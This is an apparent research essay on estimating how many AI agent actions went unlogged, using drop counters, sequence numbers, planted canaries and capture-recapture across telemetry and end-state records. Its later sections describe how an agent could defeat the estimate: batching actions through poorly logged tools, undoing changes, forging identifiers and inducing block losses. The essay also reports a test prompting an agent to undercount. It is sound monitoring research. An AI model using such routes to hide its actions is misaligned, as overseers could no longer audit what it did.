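Falco, an open-source monitor of system calls, counts the events it drops in the kernel, both in total and by rough category, such as opened files, new connections and program starts. An operator can learn that 12 connection events are missing, but not which addresses the connections went to. Falco's documentation suggests accepting a loss of 1 to 2 percent of events on the busiest servers, but if events were lost independently at that rate, almost every long session would be missing at least one.

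A drop counter of this kind counts only the records lost at the buffer, but the collector that forwards them can lose more. OpenTelemetry's *Internal telemetry* lists separate counters for items the collector refused on arrival, items it could not put in its sending queue and items it failed to send. An operator can't add these up to get the total loss, because the collector may retry a failed send and succeed, and some components may not report these counters.

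Sequence numbers, which eAudit also uses, may not reveal a loss at the end of a log. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, 2010) sets out an internet standard in which the sender numbers its log messages and regularly sends a signed block of their hashes, so a reviewer can tell which messages are missing. If a block is lost, later blocks reveal the loss. But nothing follows the last block, so if it is lost along with its messages, the log appears to end normally.

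Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose similar numbering for agents. Each channel, such as tool calls or writes to the agent's memory, gets its own sequence of event numbers, and a missing number raises an alarm. The system can detect a missing number only when a later event arrives on the same channel. If an agent makes 97 tool calls and the record stops at number 90, the record doesn't show that seven are missing. A regular heartbeat event would limit the uncertainty to the time since the last heartbeat. The proposal includes no measurements, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers don't cover unmonitored channels.

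An operator can also plant test events and count how many arrive. Grafana's *Audit data propagation latency and correctness using Loki Canary* describes a program that does this for Loki, Grafana's log storage system. By default, the program writes one artificial line a second and waits for Loki to return it. If a line hasn't come back after 60 seconds, the program searches for it in Loki directly and counts it as missing if the search doesn't find it.

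The planted lines measure loss only on their own path and at their own times. If that path failed for 30 seconds, the program would lose about 30 of the day's 86,400 lines, or 0.03 percent, but an agent that did all its work in those 30 seconds would leave no record. Planted log lines also don't test kernel probes. To test those, an operator has to run a program that makes a known number of system calls, as Sekar and colleagues did. Planted events can't reveal a route that the operator never thought to test.

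### Two incomplete lists

Capture-recapture began as a way of estimating wildlife populations. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group is marked, the first group was probably about a fifth of the population. Two incomplete logs can take the place of the two catches.

Suppose an operator matches the actions in the telemetry from an agent's session with those in a record of the end state. The operator finds 120 actions in both, 80 only in the telemetry and 30 only in the end-state record, for a total of 230 known actions.

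| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| In telemetry | 120 | 80 |
| Not in telemetry | 30 | Unknown |

Of the 150 actions in the end state, telemetry recorded 120, or 80 percent. If telemetry recorded 80 percent of all actions, then its 200 actions are 80 percent of the total, and the total is 250. That leaves 20 actions in neither log. The operator can also calculate them directly:

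missing = 30 × 80 / 120 = 20.

The calculation assumes that the two logs are independent, meaning that telemetry is equally likely to record an action whether or not the end state shows it. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists three further conditions: records of the same case are matched correctly, every case has the same chance of appearing in a given source, and the population does not change during the count. A finished agent session meets the last condition, as does a study of past deaths.

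Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives the example of hospital doctors who code a diagnosis in one database and are often responsible for reporting it to another. A case missing from one source is then more likely to be missing from the other, and the estimate is too low. An outage that removes the same actions from two logs also lowers the estimate.

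The operator can't detect this error from the counts. In the example, if 60 actions were in neither log, the operator would have the same counts of 120, 80 and 30, and would still calculate that 20 were missing.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that every population size estimate needs an assumption that the data can't test. Two models can fit the recorded cases equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. With a third list, an analyst can examine dependence between pairs of lists but still has to assume something about how all three interact. If nobody can justify an assumption for a particular dataset, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise giving no estimate.

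A study's design can sometimes guarantee that two lists are independent. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) describes studies in which one list is a simple random sample, drawn without regard to the other. An operator can't draw a random sample of actions that nobody has listed, but could choose sessions at random and run them with a second recorder that makes the agent wait instead of dropping events. Comparing the two records would show how much the usual recorder misses. However, the waiting would slow the agent, which might reduce the losses the operator wanted to measure.

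### A test with real losses

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture-recapture on agents' tool calls in five studies. The fifth used telemetry that lost records on its own. Two programs replayed sessions Theodoro had recorded earlier from two language models. The programs shared no numbering, and one sent its calls through a gateway while the other sent them directly to a tool server. One service carried out all the actions and kept a ledger of them, which gave the true count. The estimator had no access to the ledger.

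There were three kinds of log:

- The two programs sent spans describing their calls through a relay.
- The receiving side wrote access logs, which a second relay forwarded.
- The end state showed what the service held when the run was over and what it had sent out.

When a later action overwrote or undid an earlier one, the earlier action left no trace in the end state. Theodoro chose tasks with enough corrections and deletions to hide about two-fifths of all actions this way.

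Each run replayed 24 sessions in about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. In the main condition, Theodoro killed both relays at once and restarted them together 15 to 45 seconds later. The programs discarded spans when their retries ran out, and the second relay skipped the access-log lines written while it was down. On average, no log recorded 6.8 percent of a run's actions.

The estimator combines the spans and access logs into one telemetry list and compares that list with the end state, using the formula above. The spans and access logs can therefore lose the same records without biasing the estimate, as long as the end state is independent of both.

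To find a 95 percent interval, the estimator tries whole-number totals N, starting from the number of known actions. It keeps every N for which

ℓ(N) ≥ ℓ(best) − ½ × φ × 3.84.

Here ℓ(N) is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a total fits the counts, and 3.84 is the standard cutoff for a 95 percent interval. The factor φ reflects how much the sessions differ in which logs recorded their actions, and it is 1 if they differ no more than chance would explain. An outage affects some sessions more than others, which raises φ and widens the interval. A φ of 4 would roughly double the interval's width.

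Theodoro published the estimator and the criterion for success before the runs. The interval had to contain the true count in at least 90 percent of runs, even at the lower end of the margin of error. A pilot had succeeded in only 18 of 20 runs on recorded sessions, and Theodoro predicted that the main test would fail.

| Runs counted | Interval held the true count | Share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
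| 277 valid runs | 269 | 97.1% | 94.4–98.5% |
| All 300, with the 23 excluded runs as failures | 269 | 89.7% | 85.7–92.6% |
| All 300, with excluded runs scored where possible | 288 | 96.0% | 93.1–97.7% |
| 277 valid runs, without the end state | 10 | 3.6% | 2.0–6.5% |

The method met the criterion on the valid runs. If the excluded runs are counted as failures, the margin of error extends below 90 percent, and Theodoro calls the result "not shown". Most of the excluded runs were dropped because calls came too late, and most of the exclusions coincided with times when the test laptop had gone to sleep or was on battery. The exclusions probably didn't hide many bad estimates, since the interval contained the true count in 19 of the 20 excluded runs that left a full record. But Theodoro scored those runs only after seeing the results.

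The estimate was typically off by about four actions, and the typical interval was 32 actions wide. For a run of about 330 actions, that interval extends roughly 5 percent on either side of the total. The number of missing actions is proportionally much less certain, because an average run was missing only about 22.

Without the end state, the method failed almost completely. The same outage had erased many actions from both the spans and the access logs, so estimates from those two logs alone were too low by 54 actions on average.

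A simpler standard interval based on the same lists contained the true count in 250 of the 277 runs. It was about 24 actions wide, and its central estimate was nearly as accurate as that of Theodoro's estimator. The main benefit of Theodoro's estimator was a wider and more reliable interval. A software fault, which Theodoro later fixed, kept the estimator from returning an answer in one run that had no outage and complete logs.

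The evidence comes from one author and one test rig, with one short outage in each main run. The 277 runs reused the same 216 sessions, so they provide less evidence than 277 independent runs would. Theodoro's best estimate is that they are equivalent to about 95 independent runs, which would still meet the criterion, but the data don't rule out a number too small to meet it. Theodoro also works on a commercial AI gateway, though the study used nothing from that product. The code and data are public, and Theodoro says the next study needs a second rig and relays that fail independently.

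### Four silent failures

The four earlier studies used complete logs of live agents working through queues of support or infrastructure tickets. Theodoro deleted records from the logs in simulated patterns and estimated the total again, usually hundreds or thousands of times per pattern. The interval was again supposed to contain the true count at least 90 percent of the time. It fell short of that in four situations, and the output didn't show why.

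The interval was less reliable when Theodoro matched records by what each action did instead of by exact identifiers. With exact identifiers, it contained the true count in about 95 percent of trials on both support and infrastructure tickets. With matching by effect, it contained the true count in 89.3 percent of trials on support tickets and 40.1 percent on infrastructure tickets. Matching by effect can pair two different actions that did the same thing. In the earlier example, 10 such false pairs would raise the number of actions found in both logs from 120 to 130, and lower the numbers found in only one log from 80 to 70 and from 30 to 20. The estimated total would fall from 250 to 231.

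The result for support tickets also shows how much can depend on chance. Theodoro had registered one set of random deletions in advance, and it gave 94.0 percent, so the method at first seemed to pass. When Theodoro repeated the test with 30 new sets, the result fell just below 90 percent.

In another study, the agent could use a batch tool, which runs many actions in one script. The harness and the gateway each logged the script as one call. Theodoro had predicted that the agent would run 5 to 30 percent of its actions through this tool, but it ran 86 percent. The interval contained the true count in only 75.9 percent of trials, compared with 94.6 percent for sessions without the tool. An action inside a script could appear in the end state but not as a separate record in telemetry. The intervals were also much wider, but an operator would notice this only if they knew the usual width. A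 second model ran 97 percent of its actions through the tool, and the success rate fell to 20 percent.

The intervals were even less reliable when loss depended on the action. Theodoro raised the simulated loss by a fifth for actions that the end state could not show. The intervals then held the true count only 18.7 percent of the time, though they were barely wider than before. With this kind of loss, the share of end-state actions that telemetry records no longer indicates how many of the others it misses. When Theodoro raised the extra loss to four-fifths, the intervals again held the true count about 91 percent of the time, but their average width had grown from 39 actions to 1,903, too wide to be useful.

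When logs lose actions in blocks, the ordinary interval is too narrow because its calculation counts each lost action as separate evidence, although the losses in a block have one cause. When logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, this interval contained the true count in 55.9 percent of trials. The wider interval from the live study contained it in 95.2 percent of a similar set of trials, but in less than half of trials where all three logs of a session shared the same unusually high or low loss rate.

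Theodoro did not register the tests of action-dependent loss and block loss in advance. All the losses in these four studies were simulated, so the percentages show how the estimate can fail, but not how often it would in a real company.

Theodoro also tried a weak adversarial test. The prompt explained how the counting worked and asked the agent to make the total too low. The agent found no route around the logs beyond the batch tool it already had. The estimate was no worse overall than with an ordinary prompt, perhaps because nearly half of these sessions used no scripts. The agent had only one session to try, and the prompt did not name the poorly logged route, so the test is little guide to what a determined agent could do.

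### When a sequence counter is better

In the live study, Theodoro compared capture-recapture with a method that counts gaps in request numbers and adds an estimate for records lost at the end. The capture-recapture estimate was closer to the true count in 223 of 277 runs. Capture-recapture had an advantage in this comparison, because the gap method had no access to the end state.

In the simulations, a counter numbered every call at the gateway. Its numbers disappeared along with the lost records, so this method also had to estimate the losses at the end. The table shows how often each method's interval contained the true count. The figures for capture-recapture differ somewhat from those above because Theodoro used different random draws.

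| Simulated loss | Capture-recapture | Sequence counter |
|---|---|---|
| Records lost one by one | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| A fifth more loss on actions the end state can't show | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| Blocks of 12 actions lost together | 57.4% | 0% |
| All three logs of a session share one loss rate | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| 5% of actions bypass the gateway | 92.6% | 0.2% |

A counter works better when it covers every action and records disappear independently of one another. Under those conditions, its interval was 26 actions wide, compared with 39. It also works for actions whose effects are hidden in the end state. But actions that bypass the gateway never get a number. Losing records in blocks is also a problem, because an outage can remove the last dozen together, and earlier gaps are little help in estimating how many are missing at the end.

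### Six conditions

Theodoro concludes that the estimate is reliable only if a deployment meets six conditions:

1. The operator has no trusted counter that numbers every action. With such a counter, the last number is the total and there is nothing to estimate.
2. The operator can match records of the same action exactly.
3. At least two logs record each action separately on every route, and no log loses a batch of actions as a unit.
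4. One log is of a different kind from the others, such as an end-state record alongside telemetry.
5. That log is as likely to show the actions missing from all the others as it is to show the rest.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

An operator has to check these by reviewing the system's design, because the estimate doesn't show when one of them fails. Theodoro's software can check part of the design from a map of the logs, such as whether all the logs arrive through one pipeline, but it can't check whether the map is accurate.

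The third condition would be the easiest for an uncooperative agent to break, because the agent chooses which tools to use. Agents in the batch-tool study broke it without being asked to hide anything. The operator can remove batch tools or have them log every action inside a script. But logging each action isn't enough if the log then loses all of a script's lines together, which reduced the success rate to 46.9 percent in one test.

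The fifth condition can also fail, because an agent can undo its own changes and so affect what the end state shows. Honest agents do this too when they correct mistakes. In the live study, the end state showed 59.6 percent of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost and 60.4 percent of the others, so the condition held almost exactly on average. The end state showed only 44 percent of actions from the first fifth of a session but 81 percent from the last fifth. This difference averaged out partly because sessions started at different times, so each outage hit some early and others late. After an incident, an investigator may have only one session to examine, with no others to average over.

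An agent's privileges determine whether it could break the second condition. In the live study, the client library attached the identifiers, and the model's output could not change them. But a hostile program running in the same process could attach false ones. When Theodoro simulated forged entries that made up 5% of the lines in all three logs, the interval never contained the true count.

The sixth condition depends on the interval the operator chooses, but an agent could make it harder to meet by inducing gaps. The factor φ widens the interval when losses differ between sessions, so it can't account for a loss that affects every session equally. The fourth condition is safer, because the operator chooses the logs and can keep the end-state record out of the agent's reach. The first condition only determines whether an estimate is needed.

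Capture-recapture is therefore better suited to accidental losses across many sessions than to an agent that may be hiding something. If the agent is hiding actions, the estimate of 250 in the earlier example could be far too low. The 230 known actions are still a valid minimum if the records are genuine and the operator has matched them correctly.
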